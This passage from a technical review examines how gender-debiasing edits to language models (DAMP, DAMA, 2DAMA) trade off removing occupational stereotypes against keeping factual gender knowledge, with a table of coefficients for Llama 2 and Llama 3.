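DAMP should have fewer side effects of this kind than methods that subtract a direction from every text, because it has little effect on texts without an edited word. Stereotypes about professions are the most likely to be affected. An edit that balances pronouns after "nurse" could strengthen or weaken other associations with nurses, such as how educated or well paid they are. Liu and colleagues tested only items that involve both gender and occupation, so they would have missed this.

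### Gender that a task needs

A model needs some knowledge of gender. It should predict "he" after "The king laughed because", and it can't properly interpret a question about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize if it no longer distinguishes women from men. Debiasing can damage this knowledge, which may make a model worse at understanding text about women. In their 2023 study of GLUE, Kaneko and colleagues found larger losses on items that mention women or men than on the full set, with a marked drop for women.

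Limisiewicz and colleagues designed 2DAMA to limit this loss. It replaces DAMA's way of finding directions with LEACE, which makes the smallest change that removes all linear correlation with a concept. It then leaves unchanged the directions that carry mostly factual gender, which it identifies from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". The paper reports the same two coefficients as the original DAMA work, a_s for stereotypes and a_f for factual gender. The last column is calculated from the published values.

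| Model | Method | a_s | a_f | a_f / a_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 1.62 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 1.30 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

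In Llama 3, DAMA reduced the effect of factual gender by 73% and the effect of stereotypes by 74%. 2DAMA reduced them by 37% and 47%, respectively. Much of the improvement comes from making a weaker edit. DAMA with LEACE, which does nothing specifically to protect factual gender, had the best ratio of factual to stereotypical influence in Llama 3, though 2DAMA had the best ratio in Llama 2.

Stereotypes and factual gender information are hard to separate because they overlap inside the model. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 2DAMA spared 12 directions and removed 712. This erased 99.6% of the layer's covariance with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of its covariance with factual gender. Trinley and colleagues found a similar overlap between stereotypes and the recall of a person's stated pronoun.

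DAMP has an advantage here because it edits only gender-neutral occupations. Its predictions after "The king laughed because" stay the same, as long as "king" shares no token with an edited word. The risk is in sentences that combine an edited occupation with a factual cue, such as "My brother is a nurse, and". Weakening the association between "nurse" and "she" could help the model predict "he", but the edit might also change how the model uses "brother" when it processes later words. DAMP's templates exclude gendered words, so the optimisation includes no sentences like this. An easy test would be to compare the pronoun share after such sentences before and after the edit, but Liu and colleagues did not report one.
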